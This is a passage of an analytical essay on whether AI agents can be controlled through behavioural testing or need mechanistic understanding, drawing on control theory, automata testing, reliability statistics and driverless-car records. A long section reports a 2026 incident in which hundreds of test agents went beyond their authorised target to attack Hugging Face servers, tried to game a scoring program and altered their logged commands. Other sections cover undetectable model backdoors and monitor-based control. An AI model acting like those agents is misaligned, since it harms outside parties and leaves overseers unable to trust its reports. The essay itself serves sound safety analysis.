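Now suppose the heating and cooling equipment has a limit, so that any input above 1 has the same effect as 1, and any input below −1 has the same effect as −1. Both recorded inputs were within the limit, so the records would be the same. The operator calculates −1.824 as before, but the equipment delivers −1, and the tank ends at 0.8 × 1.14 − 0.5 = 0.412. The data could replace a model of the tank only because the operator assumed the tank was linear, and nothing in the data showed that this was false.

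The operator can recover from the mistake by measuring the tank again. Repeating the calculation from 0.412 gives an input of about −0.66, which is within the limit and takes the tank to 0. Feedback of this kind can make up for a wrong assumption, even if the operator never learns what it was. But it requires a second chance, which an operator may not get if, for example, a message fails to stop a payment.

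*A new perspective on Willems' fundamental lemma* (2025) cites extensions of the lemma to systems in which the input multiplies the state, and to nonlinear systems that become linear when described with suitable extra variables. Each version replaces linearity with a different structural assumption. Nobody has shown that a language model has a structure of this sort, and it isn't clear what multiplying the message "stop" by 2.6 would mean. The method of Cheng and colleagues avoids such assumptions, but its guarantees are only statistical.

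The operator of the tank controls it without knowing its mechanism. Someone who holds the mechanism view might say that the operator does understand the tank, since the two records contain its law, and Willems and colleagues remark that a rich enough recording completely specifies the laws of the system. But the law is not a mechanism, because a savings account that lost a fifth of its balance in fees each month and gained 50p for every pound its owner paid in would obey the same law, and it has no parts in common with a tank of water. The operator did need to know what form the law takes, and in practice people usually learn that from physics or from experience with similar equipment.

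### Testing a turnstile

The theory of finite-state machines suits an AI agent better, because messages are separate items, not quantities. A finite-state machine is in one of a limited number of states, and its current state and the next input determine its output and its next state. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) uses a turnstile as an example. The turnstile starts locked, and a coin unlocks it. Pushing the bar then lets one person through and locks it again. Pushing the bar while it is locked does nothing. This machine has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push.

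In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore showed that no finite experiment can identify an unknown machine unless the experimenter knows an upper limit on its number of states. If the longest test has 4,000 inputs, a turnstile that works correctly for the first 4,000 and then lets everyone through free will pass. Goodman's "grue" presents the same difficulty, but here assuming a limit on the number of states removes it.

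M. P. Vasilevskii in the Soviet Union and Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, independently proved that a finite set of tests is enough if there is such a limit. The resulting procedure, the W-method, takes the machine through every transition and then applies inputs that reveal which state it has reached. For the turnstile a push does this, because a locked bar blocks it and an unlocked one doesn't. The W-method produces three tests, each starting from a fresh reset:

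- push, push
- coin, coin, push
- coin, push, push

If the turnstile gives the right outputs in all three and has at most two states, it will respond correctly to every sequence of coins and pushes, however long. It blocks a push at the start but allows one after a coin, so the coin must have changed its state. Since there are at most two states, the other outputs determine which state follows each coin or push. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) stresses how strong this guarantee is, since a finite test of a black box establishes its outputs for infinitely many inputs.

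This is the best result in mathematics for the conformity view. Unfortunately, it becomes very expensive when the machine might have more states than it should. The W-method then has to try every possible sequence of inputs, up to a length equal to the number of extra states, before the final push. For the turnstile the number of tests is 3 × 2 to the power of that number:

| Extra states allowed | Tests needed |
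|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 3,072 |
| 20 | 3,145,728 |
| 30 | about 3.2 billion |

Thirty extra states is not many. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states, so four hidden variables could turn the turnstile's two states into 32. Testing can grow exponentially with the number of extra states, and according to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), this exponential factor is unavoidable. In the worst case, each extra state multiplies the testing by the number of different inputs, as the formula in *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) shows. That number is 2 for a turnstile, but it could be 100,000 for an agent that reads word-pieces from a vocabulary of that size.

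### Where the limit on states comes from

Chow admitted that the limit on the number of states has to come from human judgment. He was checking a design against a written specification, and he expected people to study the design to guess how many states the correct one would have. A tester with a sealed box has no design to study, and Vaandrager and Melse think there is typically no sensible way to limit such a box to a small number of states.

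Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, list other assumptions that testers usually make. One is that the machine does not change during the experiment, which is false of an agent whose developer updates the weights between tests. Another is that the specification gives the correct output for every input in every state. Nobody has written such a specification for an agent that handles email, though someone could perhaps write one that covers only whether the agent halts.

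Chow also showed that tests that use each of a machine's transitions once will catch every wrong output, but can miss a transition that gives the right output and leads to the wrong state. For example, an agent might halt and reply "stopped" while entering a state in which the next routine notification starts the task again. An operator whose tests all end at the halt will miss this. The W-method catches such faults, within its limit on the number of states, because it keeps sending inputs after each transition.

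Vaandrager and Melse propose a more realistic assumption to replace the limit on states. The tester lists scenarios that take the machine into each of its intended states, and assumes that every other state can be reached from one of these within a few inputs. They prove that if this assumption holds, the W-method and several related methods will find any fault. So the 3,072 tests cover more than the table shows, including every turnstile whose states all lie within ten inputs of the start or of the first coin. Some of those turnstiles have more than 3,000 states.

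This seems like a good way to think about an agent's operating range. An operator who worries about long tasks should include one in the list of scenarios, since an agent that fails only after ten hours of work is very far from any five-minute test. But the work required still grows exponentially with the number of further inputs, and there are 10^15 ways to add three word-pieces to a scenario.

### One bad history in a million

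Suppose that an agent obeys "stop" except after one particular history. Label the possible histories with six-digit numbers, so that there are a million of them, and suppose that the operator has no idea which is the bad one. If the operator tests 3,000 different histories, the chance of finding it is 3,000 in a million, or 0.3 per cent. An even chance would take 500,000 tests. Someone who started out thinking there was a 10 per cent chance of such a fault should still put it at about 9.97 per cent after 3,000 successes. (The record does say more about how *often* the agent fails, if the operator chose the histories at random.)

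A simple machine can behave like this. Moore used combination locks as an example. A five-digit lock that checks digits one at a time needs six states to track the number of correct digits so far, from zero to five, and a seventh for a sequence that has already gone wrong. A machine that always does the right thing needs only one state.

Someone who could take the lock apart could read the combination off its parts instead of running a million tests. Lee and Yannakakis describe a more limited kind of access, in which the tester can get a reliable report of the machine's current state. The tester then only has to try each input once in each state and see where it leads, which takes four observations for the turnstile. If every state produces a different report, the tester also doesn't have to guess how many states there are. An unexpected state will show up as soon as an input leads to it,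 and the tester has finished when no input leads to a new state.

Developers of a learned system can read its state directly, since they have access to every number inside it. But practically every new prompt puts the network into a state it has never been in before, so they can never finish exploring its states. To finish, they would have to show that most differences between states don't affect whether the agent halts. Suppose researchers established that halting depends on a single internal feature, and that only eight kinds of situation affect how that feature responds to a message. Testing each of the eight with and without a message would take 16 cases, so a modest amount of understanding would replace an astronomical number of tests. I think this is the best mathematical argument for the mechanism view, but it is only as strong as the evidence that nothing else affects halting.

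*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can give it a hidden behaviour that no feasible amount of outside testing will detect, and that for some learning algorithms even people with the full weights and training data cannot feasibly detect it. The proof is about deliberate sabotage and gives no reason to expect such behaviour from ordinary training, but it means that neither testing nor inspection can be guaranteed to detect hidden behaviour in every model from every source.

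### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, observed in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that a child learning to open a door has to find out how the handle moves the latch without seeing the mechanism that connects them. He thought people deal with much of the world this way. He also described a mechanical device and an electrical circuit that respond identically to their inputs, so someone who can only work the controls and read the dials cannot tell which is in the box. For most purposes they don't need to know, but an input they haven't tried, such as water spilled on the box, might reveal a difference.

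Ashby's law of requisite variety is about how many different responses a controller needs. Imagine that a disturbance turns a dial to one of six positions, numbered 0 to 5. A regulator sees the result and can either leave the dial alone or turn it back by one. The best it can do is turn back the odd numbers, so that the dial always ends at 0, 2 or 4. To bring the dial to 0 every time, it would need six different responses. In general:

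number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

The law assumes that any one response leads to different outcomes after different disturbances, as it does with the dial.

An operator with a stop button can only press it or not press it, while the agent may be doing any of thousands of things. The button can still halt the agent in every case because the agent turns the same message into whatever action is needed to stop, such as closing a file or cancelling a payment. The agent acquired this variety of responses in training, so the operator doesn't have to supply it.

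The law sets a minimum number of responses, but meeting that minimum does not guarantee control. An operator with a thousand commands would still do badly without knowing when to use each one. A better-known theorem covers this need to match responses to situations.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. People still repeat the title as though it were the theorem. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for example, treats the paper as establishing that effective regulation requires an internal model. If that were right, and "model" had its usual meaning, nobody could control an agent without modelling how it works.

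The theorem itself is much weaker. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are, and is zero if the outcome is always the same. Suppose a good regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another when the system is in the same state. The two actions must lead to the same outcome, because otherwise dropping one of them would lower the entropy. Using only one of them would therefore work just as well. So the simplest good regulators pair each state of the system with a single action, and Conant and Ashby call this pairing a model. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off otherwise is a model of the room in this sense.

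*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out that the original good regulator theorem covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". For example, an operator who tosses a coin to choose between "stop" and "halt", when both work equally well, is as good a regulator as any but is not a model of the system.

More seriously, the model can be almost empty. If "stop" is the best message whatever the agent is doing, the simplest good regulator always sends "stop", and that rule counts as a model of the agent even though nobody could learn anything about the agent from it. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* proves a different theorem, which does apply to every good regulator. Under its definition, a regulator has a model if an observer can consistently attribute to it beliefs about the system. Here too, the model can be trivial.

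Outcomes can also have low entropy when control fails. If an agent ignored every "stop" and carried on, the outcome would be perfectly predictable. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) concludes that the theorem is of little immediate use for neural networks, partly because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

The internal model principle, a related result from control theory that Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in the mid-1970s, has more content. Suppose a car's cruise control is on a hill of unknown steepness. If it sets the throttle in proportion to the current speed error, the throttle stays open only while there is an error, so the car climbs a little too slowly. The cruise control can hold the exact speed if it also keeps a running total of past errors. Once the error is zero, the total stops changing and keeps the throttle open by the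 right amount. The running total is the internal model because it can produce a constant push to offset the hill's constant pull. It models the disturbance and contains no information about how the engine works.

### Robust agents and causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, come closer to the result people wanted from Conant and Ashby. They prove that if a decision-maker performs nearly as well as possible under a wide range of changes to its environment, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment. If the choices are optimal, the model is exact.

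A simple case shows how the reconstruction method works. A program decides each night whether to close a mountain road, and it should close the road if the chance of ice is above 50 per cent. The chance is in fact 80 per cent. Testers heat the road on a certain share of nights, which prevents ice, and give the program the share but not which nights. If they heat it on 30 per cent of nights, the chance of ice falls to 56 per cent and the program should still close the road. At 40 per cent, it falls to 48 per cent and the program should leave the road open. An optimal program will switch at exactly 37.5 per cent, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The testers can calculate the original 80 per cent from this switching point without looking at the code. They can also work out what causes the ice by changing other things, such as the humidity, and seeing whether the switching point moves.

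A program that closed the road every night would do as well as possible while the road was unheated, but it would make worse decisions than necessary once the testers heated the road on most nights. A decision-maker therefore needs a causal model to do well in many settings, but not to do well in just one. Similarly, the wider the operating range over which someone claims control, the less plausible it is that a simple rule explains their success.

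The theorem assumes that the range of changes is very large, that the decision-maker is told what each change is, and that its decisions don't affect the parts of the environment that matter to the outcome. The last assumption holds for a decision to close an icy road, since closing the road doesn't affect the ice. It fails when an operator sends "stop" to an AI agent, because the command affects the agent. We therefore can't apply the theorem with the operator as the decision-maker and the agent as the environment to conclude that a successful operator must have a causal model of the agent.

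*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with decisions that do change the environment. It proves that if an agent can reliably achieve goals that take many steps, someone can extract a predictive model of its environment from its choices, and that harder goals require a more accurate model. By similar reasoning, an operator who could reliably steer an AI agent through long and varied sequences of tasks would have to be acting on something equivalent to a predictive model of how the agent responds to messages in different situations. An operator could have such a model without knowing anything about the network's layers, much as the child can predict the latch.

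### Whether a controller needs a model that no human can read

The models in these theorems exist as patterns of choices. The proofs don't require them to be short, to use human concepts, or to be possible to write down. A model of one mountain road contains a few numbers, but a model of everything that affects an AI agent's behaviour might contain millions. If cyclists use a model to stay upright, it is one of this kind, held in their nervous systems, and they can't read it.

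So a controller may well need a model that no human can read. Suppose a company trains a second network to watch the agent and send "stop" whenever the agent is about to do something forbidden. If this monitor works across a wide range of changing conditions, its many weights presumably encode a good deal about what makes the agent misbehave. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the company's staff could control the agent through the monitor without understanding either one, since they would be choosing a goal and reliably achieving it.

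A defender of the mechanism view will say that the staff now have to justify relying on the monitor instead. The monitor is also a learned system, and Moore's result applies to it as it did to the agent. In principle, the staff could use the methods of Richens et al. to extract the monitor's model from its choices alone. But this would require very many experiments, and the extracted model might be as hard to read as the weights.

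A monitor helps the staff if it is much simpler than the agent. Requisite variety allows this, because the monitor only has to choose between two responses, while the agent needs thousands. The monitor could have few enough states to test thoroughly, or be simple enough for engineers to design by hand, like a program that blocks every payment above a fixed amount. That program would need no model of the agent, and it would stop large payments whatever the agent's mechanism, provided that every payment had to pass through it.

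## What long records of good behaviour show

People mostly trust learned systems because the systems have worked so far. The 3,000 halts limit how often the agent can plausibly fail, but they are almost no evidence about a failure that occurs in one history in a million.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the agent ignores a "stop", and suppose that p is the same in every run and that the runs are independent. The probability of n halts in a row is then

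(1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1 per cent, the probability of 3,000 halts in a row is about 5 per cent. If p is 0.2 per cent, it is only about 0.25 per cent. Failure rates above 0.1 per cent therefore make the record very unlikely, and the operator can rule them out with 95 per cent confidence. To get the bound for any number of tests, we set the formula equal to 0.05 and take logarithms. When p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

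p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is over repeated use, so an operator who applies the rule to many agents should expect the bound to be too low for at most one in twenty of them.

A failure rate of 0.1 per cent means 1,000 failures in a million uses. The agent's real rate may be much lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests cannot show that. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the operator needs about three million tests without a failure, which would take nearly a year at one test every ten seconds. If the agent fails once, the operator needs about 4.7 million tests in total.

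We can also ask how likely the good record is to continue. Suppose someone starts out thinking that every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. After n successes, the probability that the next m uses all succeed is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 3,000 halts, this person should put the chance of another 3,000 at about 50 per cent and the chance of another million at about 0.3 per cent. Hardly anyone would start from that assumption about an agent that a company had trained to obey. But someone who expects a million more halts needs a reason from outside the record for starting out more confident.

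### Repeated tests, new uses and updated models

The operator's tests may not be independent. Suppose the operator ran 30 tasks 100 times each, and whether the agent halts depends only on the task. The operator has then made 30 independent observations, and the bound is about 10 per cent.

The bound also applies only to uses that resemble the tests. Suppose 1 per cent of customers' tasks run overnight and none of the tests did. The agent might ignore every message it receives overnight, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 1.1 per cent. Rocket engineers wrongly assumed that navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4 would also work on the new Ariane 5. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, which produced a number too large for the software to store, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996.

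Updates cause a different problem. If the developer changed the weights every month and the operator spread the 3,000 tests evenly over a year, each version passed only 250. The bound for the current version is 1.2 per cent, unless the operator has evidence that the updates did not affect halting.

The record also includes only the failures the operator notices. If the operator's checks miss half of all failures, the true bound is twice as high.

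### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers faced these difficulties long before AI agents existed. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the software researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini recall that they began studying the subject because some software was required to fail less than once in a billion hours. The rule of three applies to hours as well as tests, so showing that software meets this requirement takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take 342 years.

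Developers can record how failures become rarer as they fix faults, and extend the trend to predict later failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993) found in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that models of this kind still require far too much testing.

Developers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the answer most versions give. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, two or more will fail on the same input only about three times in a million. But an input that is difficult for one team may be difficult for the others. If the versions always failed on the same inputs, the majority would be wrong as often as any one of them. Confirming the figure of three in a million would take about a million tests, so the calculation doesn't reduce the testing needed. The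 same problem arises when a company has three copies of a model check one another's work, and copies have much more in common than programs written by separate teams.

This second result is also a problem for the mechanism view. Engineers who calculate a program's reliability from its structure must still justify their assumptions about its parts, and they usually can't do that by testing when failure rates are very low.

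The software may well still be good enough. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, thought that engineers could build software that met its requirements more often than they could demonstrate that it did. Aviation authorities therefore rely heavily on evidence about how engineers designed and checked the software. The developers of a neural network can supply much less of that evidence because they did not design its algorithm.

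Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability people can justify scientifically are relatively modest. Modest levels are often enough. For many uses of a chatbot, a failure rate below one in 1,000 would be plenty, and an operator can get good evidence for that rate in an afternoon. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they don't try.

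### Driverless cars

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule to self-driving cars. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars did not exceed that rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety by test driving alone before releasing the cars to the public.

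Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, now has a record of about the length they had in mind. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites the company's own figures of 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and 200 million by February 2026.

The number of miles driven does not by itself show that the cars are safe, since the roads might have been easy. Researchers therefore compare Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the main comparisons, including two by Kusano and colleagues. In the first, which covered 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80 per cent lower than the human rate, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55 per cent lower. Kusano and colleagues then extended the comparison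 to 56.7 million miles and eleven groups of crash types, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Insurance claims provide a partial check on these figures, because they come from people outside the company. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* reports a study of 25.3 million miles by Di Lillo and colleagues:

| Comparison group | Fewer property-damage claims | Fewer bodily-injury claims |
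|---|---|---|
| All human-driven cars | 88% | 92% |
| Latest human-driven cars with driver-assistance technology | 86% | 90% |

Waymo's cars are modern, so part of their advantage over all cars might come from better brakes and automatic warnings rather than the driving software. The second row accounts for this, and the advantage hardly shrinks. Liability claims depend partly on who was at fault, so they don't measure exactly the same thing as crashes.

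Crash reports are harder to compare because people often don't report minor collisions, whereas American regulators require companies to report crashes involving driverless cars. Kusano and colleagues corrected for this difference and for the types of vehicle and road. The corrections are estimates, and Waymo's own researchers did much of this work, but a small error in the corrections could not turn an 80 per cent reduction into an increase.

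Chance is not a good explanation either. Suppose, using invented figures, that human drivers would have had 20 injury crashes over some distance and driverless cars had four. If the driverless cars were no safer than human drivers, they would have four or fewer crashes only about once in 60,000 times.

Deaths are too rare for a similar calculation. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, human drivers would have caused about 1.9 deaths over 170.7 million miles. Cars as deadly as human drivers would still have about a 16 per cent chance of causing none over that distance. A single death raises the distance required from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The national rate includes fast rural roads, where crashes are more often fatal, so a fair comparison for city taxis would probably use a lower rate and need more miles.

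The reduction in injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, but does not prove it. In the CAST trial, drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats did not improve survival. Injuries are a much better guide to deaths than extra heartbeats were, because the same collisions cause both injuries and deaths. But a driverless car could avoid nearly all ordinary collisions and still occasionally make a new kind of mistake that kills someone.

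This is still the strongest case for the conformity view. An insurer can judge the cars from crashes, claims and miles, without looking inside the network. Waymo's engineers know much about the sensors, the maps and the software around the network, but the comparison uses none of that knowledge. The record also supports a claim of control under Chin and colleagues' definition. Waymo can adopt the goal of having fewer injury crashes than human drivers in these cities, and has reliably achieved it. A worse system on the same roads would have had more crashes, so the result was not inevitable.

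The claim concerns the fleet, so a passenger can't use it to predict what one car will do at the next junction. The company has also updated its software over the years, so the record covers a series of versions. Someone who trusts the newest version because of all those miles is trusting how the company develops and checks its software.

The record is also weaker evidence about a new city. Insurance mathematicians have a standard way of handling this, which is to combine the local record with a broader one:

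estimate = Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × broader rate

The weight Z, called credibility, is near 0 when there are few local miles and approaches 1 as they accumulate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* applies this to driverless cars whose operating conditions change. The formula is a sensible way to set a premium, but someone still has to judge which broader record is relevant. Data from Phoenix may be a good guide to another dry city with wide streets but a poor one to a city with snow.

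### The attack on Hugging Face

The record of AI agents is shorter and much worse. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with the help of a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

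The agents had clear instructions to attack their assigned target through one specified flaw. Many wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one noted. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the shared message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90 per cent quickly joined in. A few showed some restraint. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another kept using stolen credentials but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

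The attack began with attempts to cheat. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They thought the program would check their transcripts to see how they had got their answers, which it did not do, and they hoped to find out at Hugging Face how it worked. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among them.

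OpenAI did not have a clean record before July. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team saw some of this around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator access to a shared software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.

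Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response, and says its incident leaders hadn't understood how significant the messages between agents were. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The rule of three doesn't help here, because a company that doesn't recognise its failures can believe it has a long run of successes.

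OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly level during training, but the more serious kind had risen sharply. Counting every incident equally would have hidden that rise. Agents had also become more likely to probe systems they were not supposed to touch, and training had sometimes rewarded them for it.

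The 700 agents shared what they found, so their failures were not 700 separate events. METR thinks that together they did things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. Thousands of tests on properly isolated agents would have given little evidence about how the same agents behave in a group.

OpenAI argues that the tests were unlike ordinary use. The main model was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, and both models ran with reduced safeguards. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software supplied to customers reduced the models' tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. If that result holds up, the incident is weak evidence against OpenAI's control of its products. But by the same reasoning, good behaviour in the products is weak evidence of control over research models,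 which can also do harm.

A hundredfold reduction may also be too small. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one agent in 100 would attack an outside system under test conditions, and one in 10,000 would with the usual safeguards. A company that launches 30,000 agents with those safeguards should still expect about three attacks, and in July a few discoveries were enough to draw in hundreds of other agents.

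### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised.

This decision shows that tests of behaviour are good at finding failures. The operator needs thousands of successful halts to support a claim that "stop" nearly always works, but one clear failure refutes the claim that it always does. OpenAI did not need to know why the model exceeded its authority to keep it from the public. If the company retrains the model, the count of successes starts again from zero, even if the retrained model passes the same tests.

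### What the investigators could see

Both investigations of the July attack relied on text. METR mainly used the messages the agents had posted and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included each agent's chain of thought, which is the text a model writes as it works through a problem. OpenAI says it reviewed chains of thought, actions and final outputs from millions of past runs. Neither organisation describes using activations, the numbers a network computes internally.

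They learned a surprising amount this way. These agents wrote openly about their plans to deceive the scoring program, although Amodei argues that one cannot trust a deceptive system's outward behaviour. Most of what METR reports about the agents' motives comes from such passages. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI revised that monitoring after the incident, so success on this case is only weak evidence that it would catch the next one. Investigators can also count only the deceit that appears in the text.

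The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. In about 7 per cent of them, METR found that an agent had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases it found were small experiments. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs.

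METR also had far too much text to read, so it gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR did not notice these agents lying, but it could not rule it out. It also found that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying.

METR could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access that METR thinks investigators need. They should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR would also like developers to remove parts of the training data and see what changes. Most of these requests involve intervening, because transcripts of a single incident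 can't show what the agents would have done if, for example, every task had been possible.

### Why a car's record is better evidence than an agent's

A driverless car does one job in places its company chooses, and much of what it meets on the road recurs millions of times. A general-purpose agent gets new jobs from every user and new tools from its developers, so tests of a few thousand jobs may contain nothing like the next one. The theorems about black boxes provide little assurance when nobody can limit what the agent might do.

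People also notice car crashes, because a crash leaves damage and often a victim, a police report and an insurance claim. An agent can exceed its instructions without anyone noticing for days. There is also a human crash rate to compare with, but nobody seems to have measured how often human contractors break into another company's servers because their task is impossible.

Cars that run the same software can fail together, as might happen if a power cut put out every traffic light in a city. But one car's failure does not spread to 700 others. The damage one car can do is also limited, so average rates are useful to an insurer. Averages are much less informative about agents if one enormous failure causes most of the harm.

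The largest difference between the two systems may be in how unusual conditions arise. Rare hazards on the road mostly come from weather and other people, so a long drive samples them more or less at random. An agent that cannot finish its task in the expected way tries other ways, and so creates conditions that its testers never thought of. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their task was harder and when they were allowed to work on it for longer. A low failure rate on short, solvable tasks is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate on long, impossible ones. An agent may also behave differently if it can tell that a task is a test, whereas most of Waymo's record comes from carrying real passengers.

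These differences depend on how people use agents, and a company can reduce them. Suppose a shop uses an agent only to approve refunds of up to £50. It keeps the same version of the model, gives it no other tools, stops it from communicating with other agents, and has its accountants check every decision. After 30,000 refunds without a mistake, the shop could say with 95 per cent confidence that the agent gets fewer than one in 10,000 wrong, as long as customers keep making the same kinds of request. The requests will change if customers find a story that fools the agent, because they will tell one another about it.

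## Experiments that change the inputs, the setting or the training

A shop whose refund agent has a clean record would notice a new way to trick the agent only after customers had begun using it. Researchers can find such weaknesses sooner by deliberately changing one thing and checking whether a system that behaved well still does. Animal trainers faced the same problem decades before researchers began fine-tuning language models.

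### Skinner's programme and the Brelands' animals

In the 1950s the American psychologist B. F. Skinner set out to predict and control behaviour without reference to inner states. He described a chain of three links, in which an experimenter deprives an animal of water, the animal becomes thirsty, and it drinks. If each link determines the next, the deprivation must also be lawfully related to the drinking, so the experimenter can control the drinking without studying thirst. Skinner did not deny that thirst exists, but he thought it was useless for control unless someone could change it directly. In practice, people made animals thirsty by withholding water or feeding them salt.

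This is close to the intervention view, because Skinner wanted experimenters to vary external conditions and measure the effects. A direct measurement of thirst would predict drinking whatever had happened to the animal before. Skinner accepted that an experimenter without one has to know the animal's history and every other condition that matters.

Keller and Marian Breland turned this approach into a business, training over 6,000 animals of 38 species for zoos, shop displays and television commercials. Their first report, in 1951, was wholly optimistic, but *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) described animals that had learned a task well and then stopped doing it properly.

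The Brelands taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five coins for each reward of food. At first a pig would run eagerly back and forth. After some weeks or months it began to drop the coin on the way, push it along with its snout, pick it up and toss it in the air. Eventually the pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and earned too little food to live on. The same thing happened with other pigs, and making them hungrier did not help. A raccoon learned to put one coin in a box, but when the Brelands required two, it spent minutes rubbing them together. The rubbing got worse over time, although it never earned any food.

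Pigs root for food and raccoons rub and wash theirs. The Brelands concluded that trained behaviour tends to shift towards the species' instinctive ways of getting food, and called this "instinctive drift". After 14 years of work, they thought nobody could adequately predict or control a species' behaviour without knowing its instincts, evolutionary history and ecological niche.

Their evidence is a handful of cases that they picked "more or less at random" from a large number of failures, with few rates and no controlled comparisons. The pigs' behavior is still hard to dismiss, because misbehaving left them hungry. The pigs at first performed as well as the agent in the "stop" example, and the task had not changed when their performance began to decline.

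The Brelands wanted knowledge that Skinner's method left out, such as the fact that pigs root. People can learn this by watching pigs, without studying their nerves or brains. The Brelands gave up the assumption that an animal comes to training as a blank slate. This matters for language models, because a developer who gives a finished model extra training is also working on something that has already learned a great deal.

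The Brelands wanted chickens to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, but more than half of the birds scratched at it vigorously instead. The Brelands then changed the exhibit and presented the birds as dancing chickens. The show went to plan every day, but only because they had changed the plan to fit what the chickens already did.

### Two goals that fit the same training

A neural network that starts with random weights has no instincts to drift towards, as a pig does, but it can still learn something its trainers did not intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so the network cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. In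 training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the network learned to get there competently. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the network still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

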